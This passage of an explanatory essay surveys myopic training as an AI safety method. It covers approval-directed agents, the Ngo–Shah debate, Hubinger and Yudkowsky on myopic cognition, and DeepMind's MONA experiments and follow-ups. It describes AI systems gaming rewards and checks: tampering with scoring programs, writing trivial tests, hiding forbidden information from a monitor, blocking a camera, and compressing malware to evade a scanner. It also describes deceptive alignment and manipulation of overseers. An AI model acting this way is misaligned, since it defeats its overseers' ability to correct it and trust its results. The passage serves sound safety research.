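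Demand for systems that act has also influenced LawZero, which said in July 2026 that it was researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI. Separate code that people could audit would search for information and use tools, and the guardrail could block its actions. The Predictor would remain an oracle, but the system around it would be an agent, and the 2026 proof does not cover that system.

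## Myopic training and the arguments against it

Tool AI and oracle AI were meant to be safe because they would leave any action to people. Myopic training lets an AI act but uses only the immediate reward for each action (γ = 0), so later gains can't reinforce earlier actions.

The benefits of most useful actions come later, as when the warehouse robot clears a blocked aisle, so the immediate reward in myopic training has to include someone's judgement of where an action is likely to lead. In 2014, Paul Christiano had already described an AI that would work from such judgements.

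### Approval-directed agents

Christiano illustrated what he called approval-directed behaviour with an AI, Arthur, overseen by a person, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed AI instead looks for the action with the best results, even if Hugh could never have seen why it was a good idea.

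In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted that Arthur's decisions could be no better than those of the less able of the two. He hoped to raise this limit gradually by improving both together, starting with a simple AI and an ordinary person.

In exchange, he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. Hugh could also approve changes to Arthur's design, or even a new overseer, so the first version would not have to be perfect. One commenter worried about letting Hugh approve a new overseer, since a manipulator would only have to persuade him once to hand over control.

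The scheme depends on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead penalises unnecessary caution only slightly, giving a needless detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is about 0.995 and Arthur takes it.

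Another commenter raised the more serious problem that a computer that showed a simulated Hugh every possible action would eventually find a description that brainwashed him into approving. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process suggests the actions. Much of the later argument about myopic training was about whether developers could arrange that.

### Why a later gain should not tempt the AI

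In a 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described reward tampering as an investment in which the AI gives up something now to collect high rewards later. The episode was about MONA, a modified form of myopic training, and Filan said that training on one step at a time should not encourage such investments unless the overseer approves of them.

For example, an AI that keeps a company's accounts might earn a reward of 1 for each day of honest work. It could instead spend a day altering the program that scores it, earning 0 that day and 10 every day afterwards. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, honest work is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while tampering is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90. Ordinary training would reinforce the tampering if the AI ever tried it. With γ at 0, tampering is worth 0 and honest work is worth 1, so myopic training would reinforce the honest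 work.

Deceptive alignment can also be an investment, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal afterwards. An AI that never gave up anything now for a later gain would have no obvious reason to do this.

Myopic training protects only against actions whose gains arrive later. If altering the scoring program raised the same day's reward, myopic training would reinforce that too. The argument about deception also makes a stronger claim than the argument about tampering, because it concerns what the AI wants, whereas setting γ to 0 changes only what its training reinforces.

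### Myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition

Myopic cognition, a trained system's lack of concern for anything beyond its present action, is easy to confuse with myopic training. In a 2020 discussion, one participant realised after several exchanges that he had been arguing about cognition while the other was talking about training.

Myopic training gives a model no reason to form a long-term goal, but it also can't remove one that leaves the immediate reward unchanged. Similarly, an employee whose manager grades each day's work separately might still be planning to rob the company in a year, and the grading would do nothing to remove that plan as long as it never made a day's work worse.

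Long-term goals could develop in several ways. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) suggests that training might favour them because they are simpler. For example, instead of learning separate rules for writing poems and answering questions on request, an AI could learn to "be obedient", which covers both and works for new tasks. A language model trained on a short-term task might also start imitating a character with long-term plans, such as an AI that wants to escape. These accounts include no estimate of how often either would happen.

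Good performance may also require the AI to think far ahead. If an overseer rates a business decision by its likely effect over ten years, the AI has to predict that effect too in order to know which decision will get the best rating. It may do so without caring about the result, but it will have learned most of the skills that a long-term planner needs.

Evan Hubinger cared more about myopic cognition than about myopic training, because he saw myopic cognition as a solution to deceptive alignment. He thought even ordinary training might be able to produce it. Under his working definition, a myopic agent's goal concerns only its output, not the output's effects on the world. He admitted that this was still not very precise.

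### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

In 2020 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make AI much harder to train without clearly making it safer. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic cognition but thought it had another advantage.

Ngo's first objection was that myopic training gives the overseer more work. When an AI sends an email, it may not be clear whether the email was good until the reply arrives. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and wait. If the reply comes one step later and deserves a reward of 10, the training procedure credits the email with 9 (at a discount factor of γ = 0.9). In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email's value when the AI sends it.

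The disadvantage grows with the difficulty of the task. A short program can determine who has won a game of Go, and that was enough to train AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players. Ngo thought its developers would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. He made an exception for systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories, since nobody expects to see the results of those within minutes.

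Shah replied that somebody has to predict the long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait 100 years to reward an action. He did not want to leave that prediction to the AI, since people cannot trust it to choose what they would consider good. He also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole series of actions before rating each one, so that the email's rating could reflect the answer.

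Ngo called this arrangement "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would reduce the drawback. But it brings back part of the danger. If the AI's first ten actions trick the overseer into thinking that the eleventh step has gone wonderfully, the overseer will approve of all ten. Shah accepted that anyone worried about a ten-step manipulation should not wait ten steps before rating. Waiting longer therefore gives developers better-informed ratings but less protection from manipulation.

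Ngo also argued that approval good enough to guide a capable agent recreates the incentives of ordinary reward. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. There is always an ordinary reward that makes the same actions best:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and max M(s′, a′) is the highest approval available there. Suppose an overseer gives the warehouse robot approval ratings of 8.1, 9 and 10 for its successive steps towards a load behind a blocked aisle. With γ at 0.9, the equivalent rewards are as follows.

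| Action | Approval | Highest approval at the next step | Equivalent ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the aisle | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| Drive down the aisle | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Collect the load | 10 | None | 10 |

A robot trained myopically on the approval column should learn the same behaviour as one trained in the ordinary way on the last column. Both would benefit from predicting the consequences of their actions. Ngo concluded that if planning makes one dangerous, it can make the other dangerous for the same reason.

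Shah agreed about the equivalence but thought it missed the point, because people do not give perfect feedback. He mainly argued that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in approval probably won't. He used the example of an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles. If finishing the race is worth 5 and each move around the circle earns 0.1, then with a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, twice as much as finishing. With approval feedback, the 0.1 is not added up over future moves, and a person asked about the circling would have disapproved of it.

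Another commenter thought that the equivalence proved too much. Any behaviour, even random behaviour, is optimal under some ordinary reward, but nobody concludes that a system acting at random will seek power. To show that approval leads to power-seeking, Ngo would need to say something about how people actually give approval.

Ngo argued against myopic training using the example of an AI that picks berries. If the AI earns a reward for every berry, it has a reason to gain power over anything that might help it get more. If an overseer instead approves of whatever actions they expect to produce the most berries, they will approve of gaining power too. Shah answered that a person who saw the AI trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo replied that a person who noticed this could also give the AI a negative reward in ordinary training.

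Ngo's reply is strong when an overseer has plenty of time to correct the reward, but weaker when the reward is a fixed scoring rule that nobody examines until the boat is going in circles. With approval, somebody has to judge the action itself, though Ngo doubted that anyone would give up so much just to make overseers watch carefully. Shah conceded that a human giving ordinary rewards would probably have stopped the boat too. He still claimed that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards, but neither he nor Ngo offered much evidence about that for difficult tasks.

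### Manipulating an overseer who looks ahead

Ngo's last objection was that myopic training might not prevent an AI from manipulating its overseer. He imagined an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. No single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone, but the AI plans a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the novel, and the the predicted propaganda persuades them. The overseer then gives the opening a higher rating, which reinforces the AI's habit of planning such novels.

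An overseer might avoid this by predicting the plot only in outline. Ngo thought an overseer couldn't supervise difficult work that way. If an AI is building a rocket, the overseer has to know which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later to approve of making them now. Predictions detailed enough for that would probably be detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda.

This part of Ngo's argument is less convincing than the rest. An overseer can check a bolt against a drawing without reading anything persuasive, and can reject a novel for containing propaganda without reading all of it. Ngo allowed that manipulative plans might depend more on exact details than useful plans do, but considered this unlikely. He also pointed out that the propaganda might be part of what made the novel sell, in which case rejecting the novel would make the AI less useful.

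*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) generalizes that drawback. An overseer who sees less of a plan is harder to manipulate but also less able to judge the plan. If the overseer rejects anything unclear, the AI will be limited to actions with obvious, immediate benefits. Developers who need more than that have a strong reason to relax this rule.

Ngo accepted that myopic and ordinary training could differ if the AI could alter its own reward. Ordinary training, unlike myopic training, would teach it to seek out the steps where it could collect an inflated reward. But he thought that with basic precautions, an AI would be very unlikely to stumble on such tampering by accident. An AI that tampered would probably have already intended to, and he wanted to prevent that intention from forming.

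Ngo and Shah eventually agreed on where they differed. Shah expected developers to build overseers more capable than the AI they train, for instance through iterated amplification, which gives a person the help of many copies of an earlier AI. Such an overseer might be too slow for everyday use but could still train a faster AI. Shah thought it could often judge actions without calculating their consequences, much as most people reject killing one patient and using the organs to save five others. Ngo thought the overseer would usually have to estimate the consequences, so it might as well wait and observe them. He said the answer would depend on the details of amplification, which he had not worked out, and he preferred to add some myopic supervision to largely ordinary training.

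### When an agent that cares only about the present looks ahead

Even a system with myopic cognition may act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that earns an agent 1 point in the current episode (one complete run of a task) but takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. An agent that cares only about its own episode should press it. Refraining resembles deception in that both give up reward now for reward later.

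However, the agent may notice that the agent in the previous episode faced the same choice and reasoned the same way. Its own score depends on both agents' choices.

| | Previous agent pressed | Previous agent refrained |
|---|---|---|
| This agent presses | −9 | +1 |
| This agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

Pressing adds a point whatever the previous agent did. But if the two agents always make the same choice, pressing scores −9 and refraining scores 0, so an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's will refrain. More generally, if q is the chance that the two choices match, the expected score is 1 − 10q for pressing and −10(1 − q) for refraining. Refraining is better when q is above 55%.

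Agents that care only about their own episode, and cannot change what their predecessors did, can still cooperate across time if each expects the others to reason as it does. This is called superrationality. An AI in training might behave deceptively for a similar reason, if it expected its earlier and later versions to do the same.

An agent's uncertainty about when it is acting could have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it should avoid pressing the button for its own sake. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use might likewise behave deceptively because it could benefit immediately.

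An agent might also wonder whether an earlier version is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and give up a point to benefit that version in the hope of being allowed to exist. A simpler difficulty is that an agent's short-term goal might be to leave the button alone, so knowing that it is myopic is not enough to predict what it will do.

These arguments depend on the AI reasoning about copies of itself, or about whether it is in a simulation, and acting on its conclusions. One remedy is to build an agent that considers only the effects of its choice. It would press the button, because pressing cannot change the past. But such an agent might rewrite itself to reason differently, since agents that cooperate with their copies score better. A later commenter thought that the usual training methods, which reinforce individual actions, would encourage a reward-seeking AI to press if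 its training included similar choices. Another participant doubted that rewarding short-sighted behaviour would be enough and thought developers would have to examine the AI's internal reasoning.

### Hubinger and Yudkowsky on plans that reach far ahead

In November 2021 Hubinger proposed a plan for making advanced AI safe that relied on myopic cognition. Researchers would first describe a natural class of agents that could do anything people want from a powerful AI but would never deceive them. They would then find ways to recognise such agents and keep an AI within that class as it became more capable. Hubinger expected describing the class to be one of the easier steps. Yudkowsky thought it was the whole difficulty, and compared the plan to mice discussing everything they will do once one of them has put a bell on the cat.

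Yudkowsky asked how a myopic AI would design a nanosystem, a machine with parts the size of molecules. Such a design has to produce the right effects over hours and days. He argued that this work requires looking far ahead, however short-sighted each part of the AI is. Another commenter summarised this as a kind of conservation law: a plan that reliably produces chosen effects far in the future must come from reasoning about the far future. Yudkowsky endorsed the summary.

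Hubinger agreed that the AI would have to reason about the future, but denied that it would have to care about the future. His example was an AI whose only goal is to produce the answer that HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. HCH would be far too slow to run, but an AI could try to predict its answers. The AI would think about the nanosystem's effects only because HCH would, and would have nothing to gain from deceiving anyone.

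A commenter trying to represent Yudkowsky's view objected that an imitation good enough to copy the useful planning would also copy any deception. Hubinger agreed and said the answer was to imitate a process that does not deceive. Imitating the process would not make it safer, but would make it fast enough to use.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a good enough copy of a person in time. He argued that imperfect copies would become dangerous when developers combined enough of them to do a vast amount of work. If one copy answered a question by consulting ten others, each of which consulted ten more, and so on through four levels below the first, the answer would take 11,111 copies. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 67%. A mistake might be harmless if other copies caught it, but would do damage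 if they built on it.

Hubinger thought this was a fair objection to training an AI to imitate a person and then simply using many copies of it. He said training on imitation alone would probably produce an AI with some other goal that happened to give similar answers. His plan depended on recognising a truly myopic agent early and keeping it myopic, and he had not yet shown how to do either. He also thought imitating HCH would probably not be powerful enough for the tasks Yudkowsky had in mind, and suggested other short-term goals that might be.

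Ngo asked why an AI would learn to imitate HCH rather than adopt HCH's long-term goals, and why myopia would be easier to achieve than obedience. Hubinger answered that people know how to build a myopic system if it doesn't have to be capable, but don't know how to build an obedient one at any level of capability. He pointed to LCDT as evidence that a suitable agent was possible. Under this decision rule, an agent assumes that its actions cannot influence other agents, so it would see no point in deceiving people.

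A critic replied that LCDT might remove the incentive to deceive but would make the agent useless. To predict HCH, the agent would have to simulate people, but it would assume that nothing it changed in the simulation could affect their behavior. Hubinger agreed that LCDT was not the natural description he wanted and hoped to find a better one.

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about what a capable planner must be able to do, but it does not establish what goals the planner must have. Hubinger's answer depends on an AI's abilities and goals staying separate as training makes it more capable. One commenter thought they would almost certainly not stay separate, because an AI that already reasons about distant consequences needs only a small change to start pursuing distant goals of its own. Hubinger thought a suitable kind of agent could keep them separate, but he called his post a sketch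 and left most of the reasons for a longer research agenda.

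## MONA, a modified form of myopic training

In 2025 Rohin Shah, who had defended myopic training against Ngo, returned to the idea with Sebastian Farquhar and five other researchers at Google DeepMind. Their paper, *MONA*, describes a method that trains an AI on one step at a time, with any foresight in the reward coming from an overseer. They wanted to prevent bad behaviour even when nobody can detect it.

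### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

The method depends on the distinction between single-step and multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, a high total reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, as when the accounting AI spends a day altering its scoring program and then collects inflated rewards.

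Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacking to be much harder to catch than single-step hacking. If an AI has ten options at each step, an overseer who judges single steps has ten options to consider, while one who judges five-step plans has 100,000. Early steps can also interfere with the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations nobody has seen before. MONA aims to remove the incentive for multi-step hacking, but developers would still have to prevent single-step hacking by other means.

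### The ordinary, myopic and MONA objectives

In situation s, ordinary training favours the action a with the highest expected value of r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and myopic training keeps only the first term, r(s, a). MONA adds the overseer's approval to that immediate reward:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

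Ordinary training taught the warehouse robot to clear the blocked aisle, while myopic training taught it to pick up the parcel for an immediate reward of 1. Under MONA, an overseer who understands why a clear aisle is useful might give clearing it an approval of 8. Because this exceeds the parcel's reward of 1, training would again favour clearing the aisle.

So far this resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents, which the paper cites. Farquhar and colleagues also require that approval reflect how good an action looks in advance, never what happened after it. Within that limit, the overseer can put a great deal of effort into evaluating an action. A research team could spend thousands of hours on a single decision, or developers could train a model on people's preferences and use its ratings. The AI may explain why its action is a good idea, although it could then win approval with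 a misleading explanation.

### A two-step example

Suppose an AI writes a fire-safety checklist for a factory and then fixes the factory's faults. It gets two scores: an overseer's rating of the checklist from 0 to 1, and the share of items the factory passes after the fixes. An honest AI writes a thorough checklist, which the overseer rates 0.8, but the factory passes only half the items. A cheating AI writes a short list of trivial items. The overseer finds it a little thin and rates it 0.6, but the factory passes every item.

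| First step | Score for the checklist | Score for the factory | Total, which ordinary training compares | First score, which MONA compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivial checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Trivial checklist that looks impressive | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Excellent checklist that puzzles the overseer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

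Under ordinary training (with γ set to 1 for simplicity), the trivial checklist scores higher than the thorough one, 1.6 to 1.3. Under MONA, the thorough checklist scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6, because the factory's score doesn't affect how training treats the checklist. The overseer only has to like the thorough checklist more, and doesn't have to realise that the trivial one is a trick.

MONA fails if the AI can make the trivial checklist look impressive enough to score 0.9. The first step then scores higher than honest work would, so training reinforces it. The hack still takes two steps to get its full reward, but its first step is also a successful single-step hack.

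The last row of the table shows the drawback of this protection. Suppose the AI thinks of an unfamiliar test that would catch more faults than all the usual items together. The overseer can't see why it would work and gives the checklist 0.6, but the factory then becomes much safer and passes everything. The trivial checklist gets the same scores, so no rule that uses only these scores could accept the excellent plan and reject the hack. MONA would reinforce neither checklist, while ordinary training would reinforce both.

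### What the theorem establishes

*MONA* includes a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better on its objective by controlling that thing directly. When a MONA agent acts at step i, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, the state that the action directly affects, and over both parts of its current reward, but not over any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary training has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end.

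The proof traces chains of cause and effect. In ordinary training, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, which affects the next reward, and that reward counts towards the action's value. Any state on such a chain is worth controlling. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the action's value, so no chain through a later state can affect that value.

The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. It also concerns only the training objective, so it doesn't rule out a trained system that has picked up a long-term goal in some other way.

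The theorem also doesn't prove that shorter horizons are always safer. The first step of a hack might happen to look best anyway. The paper gives a related counterexample in which looking further ahead makes the outcome worse. One path might bring rewards of 1, −10 and 100, for a total of 91, and another −1, 10 and −100, for a total of −91. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path by luck. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and picks the second. In an interview with Filan, David Lindner, one of the researchers, said they had found no set of assumptions they were happy with that would give a strong guarantee.

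Two further results concern how capable a MONA agent could be. If approval perfectly reflected what the best possible agent could achieve after each action, MONA would produce the best possible behaviour. If approval instead reflected what a particular expert could achieve, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. For example, a chess player might usually choose a move that gives them a 50% chance of winning, but recognise that another would give them 60% if they played on from there. An AI that imitated the player would choose the first move, while an AI trained with MONA would choose the second.

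### Writing tests and then code

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In the first, which ran ten times for each method, the model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test for whether it was valid and correct, but was not instructed to check that the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those ten tests that it passed.

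The test score counted for only a tenth as much as the program's score, so an AI could gain by writing worse tests that made the program easier to write. In a typical case Lindner described, the only test checks that an empty list gives zero, and the program returns zero for every input.

Models under ordinary training learned to do this. They scored well on their own tests but badly on high-quality tests that were not used in training. Models trained with MONA earned a lower total reward but did better on the high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score influenced how the model learned to write tests. The MONA models also tried the hack during training, but training did not reinforce it.

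This is good evidence that the training method caused the difference, though the scoring may have helped MONA. Filan pointed out that if trivial and thorough tests earned the same first score, MONA would not favour the thorough ones, and the result would depend on which kind the model already tended to write. Lindner replied that the grader probably gave more comprehensive tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was realistic, since a person would also find it odd to see the same trivial test every time. But the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment does not show how weak the overseer's preference for thorough tests can be before MONA stops producing them.

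In the same task, some models also used a single-step hack, writing programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA does not discourage this. The researchers removed the incentive by deducting 0.002 points for every character of code, so a 300-character list of special cases would lose 0.6 points.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, which was run five times, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers did not want it to consider nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model still passed this information to the decision step undetected under ordinary training, but not under MONA. With MONA, its decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing the applicant's nationality.

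### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple simulated world so that the researchers could study longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. But the agent earns a reward of 1 for every box in the hole, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then getting both boxes into the hole. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01 and a task lasts at most 50 steps, so even the longest attempt loses only 0.5, less than the 1 earned for the second box.

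The researchers based the approval for each move on how much reward an agent that only ever pushes in one box could expect afterward. Blocking the camera doesn't help that agent, so it earns no extra approval. With a horizon of one step, the trained agent behaved as intended. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took fewer moves and later from nearly all of them. When they changed the world so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe.

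They also added random errors to the approval. The one-step agent then failed more often, but looking several steps ahead could make up for this, and at a range of horizons the agent still did the task without hacking. Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered, but he agreed with Filan that random errors are a mild test. An overseer who consistently liked the first steps of hacks would be much more dangerous than one whose mistakes were random.

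Most of these results came from exact calculation, but the team also trained a small neural network. Ordinary training produced camera-blocking in two of three runs. MONA produced the intended behaviour, even when the network started out blocking the camera every time. In that case MONA removed a hack the network had already learned, so its success can't be explained by the network never discovering the hack.

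All three tasks were artificial, and the researchers designed them to make hacks easy to find and measure. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent this way. The experiments show that MONA can prevent multi-step hacking in simple cases, but not how often it would do so in realistic ones or what drawbacks it would have.

### Why outcomes must stay out of the approval

An overseer might reasonably want to check what an action leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each task and using the result as the approval for the first step. The model again learned to pass on the forbidden information, even though they still trained it on one step at a time.

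In the factory example, this is like letting another AI fix the factory before scoring the checklist. The trivial checklist would then again earn 1.6 (its own 0.6 plus the 1.0 that follows), and the thorough one 1.3 (0.8 plus 0.5). Using a frozen copy stops the AI from cooperating with its future self, but the AI can still gain by helping the copy cheat.

A prediction market could fail for a similar reason. Traders make money by correctly predicting the final score, so if some of them noticed that a trivial checklist would get a high score, they would bet on that score whether or not they thought the checklist was cheating. The overseer would see a favourable forecast and approve the hack without understanding it.

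The paper arranges the possible kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safest end, overseers approve of an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves, which limits the AI to plans they could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect a slightly looser rule to be right in many cases. Under this rule, overseers judge how useful the action would be if the AI carried on, but they do not see what it does next. At the other end, overseers watch the whole task and add up the real rewards, which is the same as ordinary training.

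In the comments under a blog post about *MONA*, Shah recommended making one exception for an AI that uses a computer and letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

### Process supervision

The results also bear on process supervision, in which developers reward an AI for each step of its work as well as for the final answer. The method sounds like it would protect against multi-step hacking, since somebody examines every step.

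Developers who use process supervision usually still train the AI to maximise the sum of its rewards. In the factory example, the overseer scored every step, yet the trivial checklist had the higher total. Ordinary training in the test-writing and loan experiments was this kind of process supervision, and it led to hacking. The models learned to find steps that looked acceptable and also led to a high final score.

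Steven Byrnes, who had earlier defended oracle AI, commented that MONA seemed very similar or identical to a safety idea he knew as process-based supervision and believed had come from Christiano. Shah agreed that it was the same idea. According to Lindner, some people once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does, but its meaning shifted towards step-by-step rewards without myopia. Part of the team's aim was to distinguish the two methods and show which one provides the safety benefit.

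### A reproduction with a learned overseer

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an agent that already knew how to do the task properly. A real overseer would be less reliable. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried replacing the ideal approval with learned approval. He first checked the published contrast using data the original team had released. He then trained two simple statistical models, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking. The difference between their predictions served as the approval.

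| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original team's results, so they are not an independent repetition of the experiment. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent with so little training may not have learned to do either the task or the hack well, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath makes the same point, and says that longer training might produce either competence or hacking.

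MONA is supposed to work even if the overseer cannot recognise a hack, but Heath's second model learned from examples of hacking, so even a competent agent trained this way would not have tested that claim. Heath's work is most useful as a reminder that nearly all the success in Camera Dropbox so far has depended on excellent approval, and as a set of tools for testing lower-quality approval.

### How MONA fares against the earlier objections

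Ngo had doubted that myopic training was needed to prevent tampering, since he thought an AI would be very unlikely to discover tampering by accident if developers took basic precautions. The MONA experiments at least partly answer this objection, because AIs given ordinary training learned multi-step hacks in all three tasks, two of which used language models. However, the designers had made the hacks easy to reach, so the results do not show how often they would arise elsewhere.

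Ngo's argument that any approval is equivalent to some ordinary reward remains correct. The MONA paper reports a similar result, that MONA and ordinary training lead to equally good behaviour when approval is perfect. But the equivalence matters less when the scores are flawed. In the test-writing and loan tasks, the same flawed scores led to hacking under ordinary training but not under MONA. This supports Shah's reply that the argument ignored imperfect feedback, but only for cases where the exploitable reward arrives after the step that sets it up.

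The objection about manipulating an overseer who looks ahead still stands. When Filan raised Ngo's example of the propaganda novel, Lindner agreed that the best strategy under MONA might include such manipulation. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the first steps towards a hack usually look strange to people and so earn less approval than honest ones.

Filan suggested that the danger is greatest when an overseer correctly predicts that a plan will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the bad method that will produce it. For example, an overseer might approve an AI's plan to set up a company with a profit target because the company will probably meet the target, without foreseeing that it will do so by fraud. An overseer who can't predict the reward has no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresees the method can reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous combination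 was uncommon, but said the team had no general way to design approval that avoids it.

MONA largely avoids the objection that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. Hubinger had wanted myopic cognition to solve deceptive alignment, but the DeepMind team claims only to remove an incentive that ordinary training creates. Lindner agreed with Filan that the work was mostly about behaviour that training rewards, rather than goals an AI develops for other reasons. In their blog post about *MONA*, the researchers credit Ngo with the concern that an agent might think about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to them. MONA offers no solution to that, or to the possibility that short-sighted agents will cooperate with their later versions.

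Yudkowsky had argued that a plan with reliable effects far in the future must come from reasoning about the far future. MONA is compatible with this claim, since it lets the AI reason as far ahead as it can, but someone must understand enough of the plan to approve of each step. This would rule out a design for a nanosystem that no person or team could follow, so MONA excludes Yudkowsky's hardest case.

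The extra work for the overseer is still a serious drawback. MONA saves a little computation, but Lindner expected the work of providing good approval to outweigh that saving. Somebody has to judge an email before the reply arrives, as Ngo complained. However, the results with random errors suggest that the judgements need not be very accurate, at least in a simple grid.

The objection about usefulness also stands. Ngo had used AlphaGo to show how much an AI can learn when nobody has to judge its individual moves. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have made it difficult, perhaps impossible, for AlphaGo to learn move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that surprised the best human players and turned out to be brilliant.

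Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this example was a little unfair to MONA. Commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it, and top players might have given it a reasonable score. He thought some opening moves introduced by AI were better examples, because people often had to look about ten moves further ahead to see why they worked. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA could produce clearly superhuman systems, because people can recognise a good research proposal that they could never have written. The experiment would test these intuitions without needing a language model.

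### Advice against using it, and what has happened since

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of 2025, because those systems were too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify giving up performance. Instead, they recommended watching for reward hacking and correcting the reward whenever hacking appeared. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers did not trust their monitor to catch them all.

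They also warned against including a monitor's output in the reward during ordinary training. Suppose an AI trained to make money online starts sending malicious software, and a scanner detects it. If developers penalise the AI whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the AI may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. MONA would not encourage the compression unless it looked like a good idea to the overseer.

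Shah explained in the comments on the blog post that developers "probably don't want to use MONA" because there was not much serious reward hacking at the time, and hardly any of it took several steps. This advice assumed low-stakes mistakes, so the reasoning looks weaker after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored. Nobody has shown that ordinary training taught them to do this, or that MONA would have prevented it.

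Later research on language models has mostly studied the problem rather than this remedy. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves hacking over several turns to future work, and suggests that it may become more pronounced as agents take on longer tasks. Shah had said in the blog discussion that the core team had moved on to other work. They had tried more realistic tasks at the start, but found it too hard to get even ordinary multi-step training working on the language models of the time. He expected that this had since become easier.

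Two other papers from 2026 suggest that single-step hacking will be a considerable problem in its own right. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in simple grid worlds. In one of them, GPT-5-mini was supposed to complete laps of a track but moved back and forth between two squares, collecting the same reward repeatedly. When the researchers trained smaller models in such worlds, the models settled on nearby sources of reward before they had found the safer behaviour. Assigning credit to individual actions more precisely did not solve this.

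They did not test MONA, but a short horizon alone would offer little protection against a loop that earns reward every two moves. The overseer's approval would have to discourage the loop. This should be easy when the AI is visibly making no progress, as Shah argued about the circling boat, and harder when the repeated action looks useful.

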